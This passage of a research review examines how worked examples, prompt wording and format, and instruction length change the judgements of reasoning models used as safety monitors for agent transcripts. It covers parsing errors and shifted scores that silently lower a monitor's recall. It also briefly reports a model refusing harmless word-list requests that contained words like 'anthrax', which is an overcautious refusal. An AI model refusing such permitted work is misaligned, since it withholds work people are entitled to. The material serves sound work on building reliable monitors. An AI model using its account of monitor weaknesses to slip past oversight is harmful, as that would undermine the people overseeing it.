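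These models had stopped benefiting from worked solutions even though they had no reasoning training. This supports the rival explanation that examples become redundant as models become more capable, whatever the source of the capability. Redundancy doesn't explain why examples did harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Traces from R1 left the instruction-tuned models' scores roughly unchanged, while similar traces lowered the reasoning models' scores by several points. However, the two studies used questions of very different difficulty, and neither tested the same traces and questions on both a reasoning model and an equally capable instruction-tuned model.

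### The same model before and after reasoning data

Base models, by contrast, still depend on examples. Yandex, a Russian technology company, tested several of them for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on its own open model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero on hard reasoning tests without examples, but with one example it solved 38.1% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Longer worked solutions also generally raised base models' scores on mathematics.

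Yandex also published scores for its own model before and after a final training stage on 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent transcripts. Yandex calls both versions base models, but the later one has had reasoning training in the sense used here. Few comparisons isolate the effect of training as this one does. The figures below are the share of LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

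| Prompt | Before reasoning stage | After reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 37.1% | 80.9% |
| One worked example | 63.1% | 69.0% |
| Effect of the example | +26.0 points | −11.9 points |

The example helped considerably before the reasoning stage but hurt after it. The sampling settings may have differed between the two prompts, as they do elsewhere in Yandex's report, but a constant difference would affect both columns, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal by itself. Yandex's explanation is that an example limits how long the model reasons on harder problems. An example of moderate length makes a weak model reason for longer than it would alone, and makes a strong model stop sooner.

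The training stage used no reinforcement learning, so a reward that never depended on examples can't explain the reversal. The result also comes from a single benchmark, and general capability rose along with reasoning, so their effects can't be separated.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. Going from one example to four raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 81.9% to 88.6% with reasoning on, and from 89.9% to 95.2% with it off. The gain was slightly larger with reasoning (6.7 points versus 5.3), which counts against the hypothesis that writing out reasoning makes worked examples less useful. *SyntaxBench* attributes the lower scores with reasoning to extra variation in output format. The additional examples may have reduced that variation.

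### Length as a rival explanation

A long worked solution adds thousands of words to a prompt, and the length alone could hurt the model's performance. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) measures how distracting text placed before the question affects a reasoning model. A few hundred tokens can shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer additions cut it by half. The study ran 30 olympiad-style problems 50 times each and found that accuracy dropped mostly on those of medium and high difficulty.

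This could account for part of the damage that Wang and colleagues found. They compared prompts containing examples with prompts that had nothing added, not with prompts that had unrelated text of the same length. The copied steps in their case studies show that content matters as well, but case studies can't show how much of the loss each cause explains.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, provide some evidence that prompt length is not the only reason worked examples change a model's accuracy. They gave three models of about 8 billion parameters either a plain instruction to work step by step or three randomly chosen correct solutions. On 500 mathematics problems, the solutions raised Gemma 4 from 67.7% to 77.9%, lowered Qwen3 from 83.2% to 79.8% and lowered Ministral 3 from 87.5% to 68.1%. On questions that require combining facts from several documents,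 they raised Ministral 3 by 4 points. If length were the only cause, it would have to help some models and harm others, and its effect on Ministral 3 would have to reverse between tasks.

The pattern on mathematics also fits the capability explanation, since only the model with the lowest starting score gained. But all three models lost about 2 to 5 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The same could happen with monitoring prompts, where an example may draw the model's attention away from the written rule.

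### Correct labels that mislead

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) controlled more directly for disruption of the prompt. Their models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 32 labelled cases in the prompt. They then added a negation to some of the cases and changed the labels to match, so every case remained correct. For example, "I can say this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative.

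When all 32 cases had this form, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the cases with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", had only a mild effect, so neither the number of cases nor a general disruption of the prompt can explain the loss. Qiu and colleagues argue that the model learns a misleading pattern from correct cases, in which positive words keep leading to a negative label, and applies it to sentences without a negation.

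The loss of accuracy depended on how many typical examples remained. With 28 of the 32 examples edited at random, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 88.6%, so the four remaining typical examples prevented most of the loss. Position also mattered for Llama-2-7B, whose accuracy was 72.9% with 28 edited examples in random positions but 58.1% when they were the last 28, closest to the question.

Misleading cases barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. Qiu and colleagues describe all their models as instruction-tuned or chat-tuned, and they did not set out to compare reasoning settings. Their results therefore show that model strength protects against misleading cases, but they do not show whether reasoning does.

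Yandex observed a similar effect while developing its model. An experimental version gave ages when asked how old certain people are or were. After one example that stated the poet Pushkin's year of birth, the model interpreted the same question differently for other dead writers and gave their years of birth, but it still gave ages for living writers. The effect disappeared when Yandex trained the model on the same kind of material in more varied wording.

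### What an example can add to a classification task

In mathematics, the answer follows from the question. A worked example can improve the way a model gets there, but it adds no fact that the model needs, so a strong enough reasoner can do without it. Many monitoring decisions are different because the right label depends on the case and on a convention that the operator has chosen:

mathematics: answer = f(question)

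monitoring: label = f(case, convention)

Suppose a credentials monitor has to judge 100 transcripts. In 80 of them the label is obvious. The other 20 depend on whether outside contractors count as people who may see a key, and the rubric doesn't say. A monitor that reasons perfectly will label either 100 or 80 of them correctly, depending on which reading it adopts. If both readings are equally plausible, its expected accuracy is 90%. Further reasoning can't raise this figure, since nothing in the transcripts settles the question, but one labelled contractor case can raise it to 100%. (The numbers are invented.)

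The mathematics experiments don't test this use of examples, and neither does MedQA, where medical knowledge determines the answer. Text classification also depends more on meaning and context than on explicit deduction, according to *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which compares seven reasoning strategies on five classification datasets. The paper finds that a task's subjectivity affects how much reasoning helps. A task is subjective when its reference labels contain choices that a model can't derive.

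Several experiments show that models take information from examples when they can't get it elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tested two models on pictures in which the correct count conflicts with what a model has learned about the world. Without examples, the models often gave the correct count a probability near zero. Sixteen examples raised that probability substantially. An operator's rule that a certain kind of exposed token is harmless may also contradict what a model has learned about security.

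The labels in worked examples have to be right. Min and colleagues found that random labels did little damage on tasks the models already knew. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used tasks where the model has to infer the rule from the examples. One wrong example among eight lowered accuracy considerably across model sizes, and the wrong answers often followed the rule that example implied. A mislabelled borderline case in a monitoring prompt could therefore do more damage than a mislabelled obvious one.

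If the convention can be put into words, stating it may work better than showing examples of it. *TwinICL* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning enabled on short sequence tasks, such as reversing seven items. When the prompt stated the rule, the model answered all 100 text questions correctly on each of four tasks. With sixteen examples and no stated rule, it scored 96% on picking the most frequent item, 72% on rotating a sequence, 65% on reversing one and 52% on merging adjacent duplicates. The model often failed to infer these rules from sixteen examples, even though they are far simpler than a security policy.

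On the text questions, the stated rule alone already gave a perfect score, so adding the sixteen examples could not improve it. When the items were images, the examples raised accuracy on merging duplicates from 92% to 99% and changed accuracy on the other three tasks by no more than 2 points. Examples can therefore complement a rule that is somewhat difficult to apply. For the contractor case, the natural choice is to write the convention into the rubric and keep a borderline case as an example for whatever the wording does not settle.

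Some of the harms seen in the mathematics experiments could still occur in monitors. Transcripts from one coding agent share commands, file names and error messages, and this kind of surface similarity led models to copy from examples. A monitor might give a new transcript the example's score because both involve a payment key, even if the new key is a placeholder. A prompt that contains only borderline cases also resembles the edited prompts of Qiu and colleagues, in which every label was correct but no case was typical. In their experiment, a few ordinary cases prevented most of the damage in the newer of the two small models.

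## Experiments that change wording and format

Unlike a worked example, a new separator or a synonym should add no information to a prompt. If an edit keeps the meaning, an operator would want the monitor's output to stay the same.

### Format spread in older models

Sclar and colleagues generated prompt formats from a small grammar. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A prompt joins several fields with spaces, line breaks or other marks. The researchers varied the separators, the marks between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of lists, but kept the instruction and the solved examples fixed. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

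The median spread is 7.5 points, but some cases are extreme. On a task with four possible labels, a format with "passage:" and "answer:" gave 4.3% accuracy, and deleting the two colons raised it to 82.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the colons made the model systematically choose wrong labels. On another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

A wider search over 320 formats found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The measured spread grows with the number of formats tried. Going from 10 to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks. A small spread across two or three prompts is therefore much weaker evidence of stability than one across hundreds.

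Part of the measured spread depended on the scoring method. When the output had to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more, compared with 11% when the scorer used the valid label to which the model assigned the highest probability.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models without native reasoning with 12 prompt templates. When the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct.

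This is strong evidence about benchmarks, but it is less reassuring for monitors. A monitor that takes its score from the probability of one token, as in Martin and Roger's setup without reasoning, uses the same kind of scoring that made Gemma-2 look unstable. Unless the operator adds a second step to read the output, an answer that appears in an unexpected place will be missed. Human annotators in the benchmark study also found that at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions they checked.

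### Changed answers, unreadable answers and shifted scores

Suppose an operator renames the tags around the score in a credentials prompt. The edit could affect the monitor in three ways.

The model may reach a different judgement, so that a leak it used to flag now passes as harmless. This is a changed answer.

When the wording or format of a prompt changes, a monitor may reach the same judgement but write "8/10" outside the expected tags. The program that reads the output then finds no score or the wrong number. Better parsing can fix these unreadable answers without any change to the model.

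After the prompt changes, the model may still label a transcript a leak but score it 6 instead of 8. A test that compares only labels can easily miss this shift.

Experiments on reasoning models usually report average accuracy, which doesn't distinguish answers that changed from answers that could not be parsed. It also misses changes in score that leave the label the same.

### Law school questions under three prompts

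The clearest evidence of stable answers comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test using three prompts. Six of the models were large or mid-sized, and two were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The minimal prompt simply asked for the answer. The structured prompt described the model as an expert instructor and told it to identify the premises, eliminate each wrong option, and confirm the choice. The third prompt told the model to respond with only a letter.

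Ku also shuffled the answer options and, in a separate experiment, sampled five responses to each question. The table covers 1,037 questions from older tests. The first four columns of figures show accuracy. The next shows how many questions changed between right and wrong after shuffling, and the last shows how often all five samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Shuffled | Changed by shuffling | Five samples agree |
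|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
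| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 25.0% | 44.6% |

No prompt changed any of the six larger models' scores by more than 0.8 points. The small models' averages were nearly as stable, but only because their changes cancelled out. After shuffling, R1 Distill 7B got 150 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and 158 right that it had missed. Its five samples disagreed on most questions anyway, so random sampling probably explains most of these changes.

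Taking a majority vote over the five samples raised accuracy by 0.4–1.7 points for the larger models and 3.9–4.9 points for the small ones. The vote corrected 18 of the about 28 errors in GPT-5's first sample, so Ku's conclusion that the larger models repeat the same errors every time is too strong for GPT-5. That first sample scored 97.3%, compared with 98.8% in the main experiment, so a second run changed GPT-5's accuracy more than any of the prompts did.

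Ku could turn thinking off in only two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Doing so lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5, mostly on logical reasoning questions. On a newer test of 77 questions, GPT-5 lost 5.2 points (four questions) and Claude Opus 4 lost 7.8 (six questions). Turning thinking off lowered accuracy far more than changing the prompt did.

Ku's results don't show that thinking made the prompts irrelevant, because they include no prompt variations with thinking off. GPT-5 might have been just as stable without thinking. Accuracy near 98% also leaves little room for an effect, and models may have seen the older questions in training, although they did about as well on the newest test. Each question has one correct answer that the model can derive, unlike a monitor's borderline cases.

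The result for the letter-only prompt is still useful. The larger models could reason before starting the visible answer, which probably explains why restricting that answer to a letter hurt their performance so little and why the structured prompt helped so little.

### Missing templates and noisy tests

A chat template wraps the user's text in the markers used in training to show where the request ends and the model's answer begins. Leaving out the template is an error in running the model and should not count as a change of wording.

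Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested changes in wording and format on nine small reasoning models. They compared a mathematics prompt in the chat template, the question alone in the template, and the question without the template. The models did best with the mathematics prompt and the template. Omitting the template lowered accuracy, especially for models built on instruction-tuned models, although some base models may do better without it.

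Only the difference between the first two settings is about wording, and it isn't a pure paraphrase because the mathematics prompt also specifies how to write the final answer. The template can affect whether the model reasons. The plain template, as printed in the paper, ends in an empty reasoning block. If the experiment used this form, it may also have led some models to skip their reasoning. Ge and colleagues' very low scores with a bare "Question:" and "Answer:" format probably also result from template errors.

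Small tests make either effect hard to measure. Across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5–15 points. The largest were on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 questions, so each question is worth about 3 points. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

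They also compared two evaluation programs, which can differ in their templates and how they extract answers. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. With three runs per model, that 4.5-point gap could easily be noise. A shift of a few points after a prompt change could also be noise if the test is small and run only once.

### When a program can't read the answer

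Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, put seven open models through one pipeline with the same prompts and the same rules for extracting answers. For Phi-4-Reasoning, they also ran a lenient parser that searched the whole output for a likely answer. These are its results with no examples and no instruction to reason:

| Questions | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Strict parser found no answer |
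|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 30.3% | 84.9% | 0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 4.2% | 45.4% | 95.8% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | 3.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

Phi-4-Reasoning's very low strict scores are not a reliable estimate of its arithmetic ability. Manik and Wang attribute the failures mainly to missing final answers and wrongly formatted outputs. On GSM8K, the pipeline probably cut off many outputs before they reached an answer. It stopped each output at 512 tokens, and the model's outputs averaged about 2,000 characters, which is roughly that length. The lenient parser may then have credited numbers from unfinished reasoning, so the model's 45% under that parser is not a reliable estimate either.

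The ARC-Challenge result would worry a monitor's operator more. The strict parser always found a letter, but often not the one the model had chosen. An operator can at least notice a missing score, but if the parser picks up the wrong number, perhaps from a sentence in which the model quotes the rubric, the result looks like an ordinary score.

Such an error can even produce a high score. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the original data listed the correct option first in every question, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored at least 99.6%. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the parser, the model's accuracy fell to between 0.6% and 10%, below the 23.8% expected from always choosing the first option.

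Contradictory format instructions also lowered accuracy. On the corrected TruthfulQA questions, one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but still allowed only the answer in the output. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 41.8% with this prompt and 60.2% without the request to reason. On ARC-Challenge, Manik and Wang resolved the contradiction by allowing a few short steps and requiring the answer on a marked last line. Average accuracy across four models rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. With a different parser, it rose from 72.9% to 92.0%, so easier parsing explains only part of the gain.

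Ku's letter-only prompt did not cause this harm. The difference is likely due to the space available for reasoning, since the pipeline here limited multiple-choice outputs to 256 tokens, including any reasoning the model wrote. "Answer only" is probably a safe instruction for a reasoning monitor if the monitor has a separate place to reason and enough space to do it.

### Safety judges and reworded policies

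Safety monitors are more like language models that judge other models' outputs than models that take exams. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges compared answers to ten questions under two prompts, with 20 trials each. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. But the sample is tiny, and one of the prompts included step-by-step instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

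Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a more careful test on transcripts of AI agents. Their judges read a transcript and a written policy and answered "safe" or "unsafe". Some rewrites of the policy changed the sentence structure, some replaced words ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and others moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators certified that these rewrites kept the meaning. Weng and colleagues also reran the original prompt and subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself:

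excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a rerun

Excess flips reached 9.1% of verdicts for the four smaller judges, which include GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for three of these four. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, had no excess flips.

Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost always towards "safe". In Weng and colleagues' data, the smallest effect of a real policy change was more than three times the largest effect of a rewrite, which suggests that judges react more strongly to meaningful edits than to meaningless ones. Weng and colleagues conclude instead that the two reactions are comparable in strength. The judges clearly follow the policy, but a 9% change in verdicts from moving a few sentences is still a problem for an operator who believes that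 nothing has changed.

Parsing failures also occurred in this experiment, where the verdict had to be in a structured data format. They reduced Gemini-3-Flash's usable transcripts from 300 to 245, even though the pipeline allowed two retries. Each transcript required eight calls, so the failure rate per call was probably well below the 18% of transcripts lost.

### Scores that shift while the label stays

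Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much rewording an instruction changes a judge's labels and scores. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks, each under two instructions with the same intended meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also saw the same instruction twice. To calculate the effect of rewording, they subtracted the judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings from its agreement with itself when the instruction was repeated.

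On average, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant passage, 4.5 for choosing the better response, 5.7 for judging facts and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop was only 7.4 points. So about 59% of the 18.1-point drop came from scores that changed without crossing the line between low and high. A different line would give a different percentage.

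Average accuracy can miss these shifts because it depends only on which side of a cut-off each score falls. In an invented example, 100 harmful transcripts all score 8, and after an edit 50 of them score 6. A developer who tests the monitor with a cut-off of 5 measures 100% accuracy both times, but for an operator who flags scores of 7 or above, recall falls from 100% to 50%. A drop from 9 to 7 wouldn't change the operator's decisions, but any further drop would make the monitor miss those transcripts.

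A judge's own randomness can hide the effect of wording. GLM-5.2 gave the same coherence rating on only 67% of identical repeats, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Because its agreement was already low, it had less to lose when the prompt was reworded, so its drop of 5.4 points, compared with an average of 18.1, is not good evidence of stability. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret results where agreement on repeats is below 90%.

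### The missing comparison with reasoning off

Almost no published work measures the format spread of one model with reasoning on and off, or of a closely matched pair, on classification or judging. *JudgeSense* includes one near pair, Mistral Small and Magistral Small, the same company's reasoning model of similar size. When prompts were reworded, Mistral Small lost 11.4 points on facts, 12.6 on coherence and 11.4 on relevance, while Magistral Small lost 14.0, 12.4 and 8.8. The differences go in both directions, and the uncertainty interval around each figure is about 10 points wide, so the pair provides no evidence that reasoning makes a judge more or less stable.

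Other studies tested rewording but did not isolate the effect of reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant difference when it reworded an instruction for three reasoning models, but it did not test matched models without reasoning. Tang and colleagues found that rewording hurt one model more after it was trained on a single template, but they compared the model before and after training, not with reasoning on and off.

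Ku had three prompts and a way to turn thinking off, and could have directly tested whether writing out reasoning makes a model less sensitive to its prompt by running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on each prompt with thinking on and off. A version for monitors would also need borderline transcripts, dozens of formats, repeated runs, and saved raw outputs to distinguish parsing failures from changes of judgement.

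## Experiments that lengthen the instructions

Monitoring prompts tend to grow because operators can add a line for each missed leak or false alarm they find. Whether the added lines do harm depends on what they contain, and researchers use "length" to mean three different things.

A prompt can explain the same rule at greater length, for instance with a paragraph on why a key in a public repository scores 9. It can also contain more rules, such as separate lines for passwords, cookies and signing keys. Or the prompt can stay the same while the model gets more material to judge, either a longer transcript or several transcripts in one request.

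Most of the studies below vary the number of rules. Almost none isolate the number of words per rule, apart from a small check in *ReasonIF* and later experiments that shorten a monitoring prompt. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, finds that compliance generally falls as instructions get longer and as they contain more constraints. Longer instructions usually contain more constraints, so the two trends may be the same effect.

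*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models with many items at once rather than longer instructions. The tasks were ones that the models do well one item at a time, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. Performance dropped slightly with 20–100 items and collapsed with more. This result matters to operators who score transcripts in batches to save money, but it is hardly evidence about the effect of long policies.

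### Hundreds of rules at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, varied only the number of rules. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include a list of 10 to 500 exact words. The team tested 20 models from seven providers, with five runs at each list length. A program calculates the share of the words that appear in the report, so the score measures average success per rule.

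The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 69% of 500 required words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had fallen to 43% at 100 words.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues attribute the top models' advantage to reasoning. But Grok 3 without reasoning scored 61.9% at 500 words, almost the same as o3 at 62.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 30.9%. Results for one model under two settings are better evidence of reasoning's effect. The table gives the percentage of words included.

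| Model and setting | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning off | 94.6 | 67.9 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning on | 81.8 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 94.8 | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| o3, medium effort | 98.4 | 91.8 | 51.6 |
| o3, high effort | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |

Reasoning helped Opus 4 considerably at 250 words, and more effort probably helped o3 at 500. For Sonnet 4, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The drop for Opus 4 at 100 words looks like the result of a single bad run, since the standard deviation there was 31.8 points. Four runs near 96% and one near 25% would produce both that standard deviation and the average. A small test could easily miss a monitor that usually followed its rubric but occasionally ignored most of it.

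The models also missed later rules more often than earlier ones. This bias was weak in short lists, peaked at around 150–200 rules, and weakened again as the lists became too long for the models to handle.

These limits have since risen considerably. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, repeated the experiment in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Three of the original models gave much the same results as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the test to thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000. Arize published no comparison with reasoning turned off, so the improvement could come from reasoning or from other advances made that year.

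Some of the new failures would matter more to a monitor than an omitted word. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because the list contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". A monitor's policy on weapons or poisons would contain such words too.

IFScale is probably too easy a test of a long rubric in one respect, because including a word takes no judgement, whereas deciding whether a contractor may see a key does. It is probably also too hard, because every word on the list counts towards the score, while only a few lines of a credentials policy apply to any one transcript. For example, losing track of the line on signing keys leads a monitor to make a mistake only when a transcript involves a signing key.

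### A few rules and a hard problem

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, also varied the number of rules, but only from one to three. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems with added rules about the form of the response, such as "no commas", "exactly three bullet points" or a required closing phrase. Hard accuracy is the share of responses that obey every rule, and soft accuracy is the average share of rules obeyed.

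Even the best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every rule in only 50.7% of its responses. As the number of rules rose, hard accuracy fell in all the models, but soft accuracy stayed level or even improved. Hard accuracy therefore fell because a third rule gave the models another chance to fail, not because it made them worse at following the first two.

In IFScale, by contrast, the success rate per rule falls as rules are added, so hundreds of rules do interfere with each other. Contradictions between rules may cause trouble much sooner. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that growing conflict between them was an important reason why performance declined. A monitoring policy could easily contain such conflicts after several months of added exceptions.

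Fu and colleagues also compared models before and after reasoning training, which few studies do. Qwen2.5-7B's hard accuracy was 16.0% before training. It fell to 7.9% after distillation and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone, but only to 14.5% when the reward also covered the tags around the reasoning. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn to disregard instructions that earn no reward. However, hard accuracy in the other three models fell by at most about 2 points, or nine problems out of 420. All four models started at 16% or lower, so their results are a poor guide to finished products that have had much more training in following instructions.

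Compliance was lower in responses with longer reasoning. That alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers compliance, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and may also distract the model from the rules. Fu and colleagues therefore used two interventions to test whether the effect was causal.

Researchers first made a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reason for longer by inserting "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Its soft accuracy on school arithmetic fell steadily as they raised the number of insertions from two to eight.

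Fu and colleagues also repeated the rules at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's formatting also improved, but its share of correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. They conclude that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the answer.

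Their rules are unrelated to the problem, though. A model can reason correctly about geometry without thinking about a rule on commas. A monitor's reasoning is about its policy, so the model has much more cause to return to it. The part of a monitoring prompt most like these rules is the output format.

### Whether attention to the rules fades

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for the cause inside the model. They added reasoning but kept the instructions the same, so they didn't vary length in any of the three senses. They tested on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with one to three checkable rules each, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions whose rules depend on each other.

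Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Native reasoning lowered scores much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without it and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. The large losses therefore come from prompted reasoning, mostly in instruction-tuned models. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports that such reasoning often only paraphrases the instructions, which may explain the losses.

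For each token it writes, a language model distributes attention over the earlier text, in weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues measured the average weight on the words of the rules while the model wrote its answer:

attention drop = weight on the rules without reasoning − weight on the rules with reasoning

The drop was usually positive, and it was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning diverts the model from its instructions.

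Some drop in attention to the instructions is unavoidable, because total attention is fixed and the added reasoning text takes a share of it. The difference between good and bad cases is more informative, but it is a correlation, and the published comparison comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance. If attention faded with distance, as Fu and colleagues suggest, longer reasoning should have reduced compliance more.

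Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner comparison on IFEval by turning native reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, the share of prompts where a model obeyed every rule fell by only 0.6–3.5 points, but 10–20% of prompts switched between pass and fail, in both directions. Reasoning raised the scores of four Tencent Hunyuan models by up to 3.3 points, and 19–24% of their prompts switched.

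Senthil Kumar then sorted the rules by how reasoning had affected Qwen3's performance on them. With reasoning on, Qwen3 did better on "planning" rules, which involve counting or coordinating parts of the response, and worse on "precision" rules, which a single stray comma or extra word violates. Because these groups are based on the Qwen3 results, only the Hunyuan models provide an independent test. Reasoning raised their scores by 11–20 points on planning rules and lowered them by 5–10 points on precision rules.

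Longer answers explain much of the loss on precision rules, since a stray comma is more likely in a longer text. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss in Qwen3 shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

Senthil Kumar also used a small search model to score how relevant each piece of reasoning was to the rule in question. For planning rules, relevance was highest in the cases that failed with reasoning on and passed with it off. In those cases, the model apparently considered the rule at length and then broke it, which counts against the idea that models simply forget the rules.

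A credentials prompt contains both planning and precision rules. "List and assess every credential" resembles a planning rule, so native reasoning should help with it. "Put only the number between the tags" is a precision rule, and reasoning may slightly increase mistakes in following it.

### Rules about the reasoning itself

Apollo Research's credentials prompt also specifies the steps the model's reasoning should follow. *ReasonIF* tests how well six open reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning, using 300 mathematics and science questions.

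Each question came with one of six rules: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or avoid commas. In one condition, the rule applied to the model's native reasoning. In the other, it applied to reasoning the model had to write out in its visible response.

The models followed the rules 15.6% of the time in their native reasoning and 57.3% of the time in the visible response. The most compliant model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, reached 25.0% and 78.7%. Compliance varied greatly with the type of rule. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model wrote its native reasoning in JSON or in capitals.

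Telling models they had broken the rule and letting them try again raised average obedience in native reasoning by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on examples of obedient reasoning raised its score from 11% to 27%, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

The rewording check is one of the few tests that use more words to state the same rule. The longer prompt added a sentence saying that the reasoning must go between the tags that mark it, in case the models hadn't understood which text the rule covered. Three models showed no significant difference between the prompts. *ReasonIF* concludes that reasoning models are largely insensitive to wording when the meaning stays the same. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one alternative prompt, especially since the models already obeyed so rarely that a worse prompt could hardly have lowered the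 rate.

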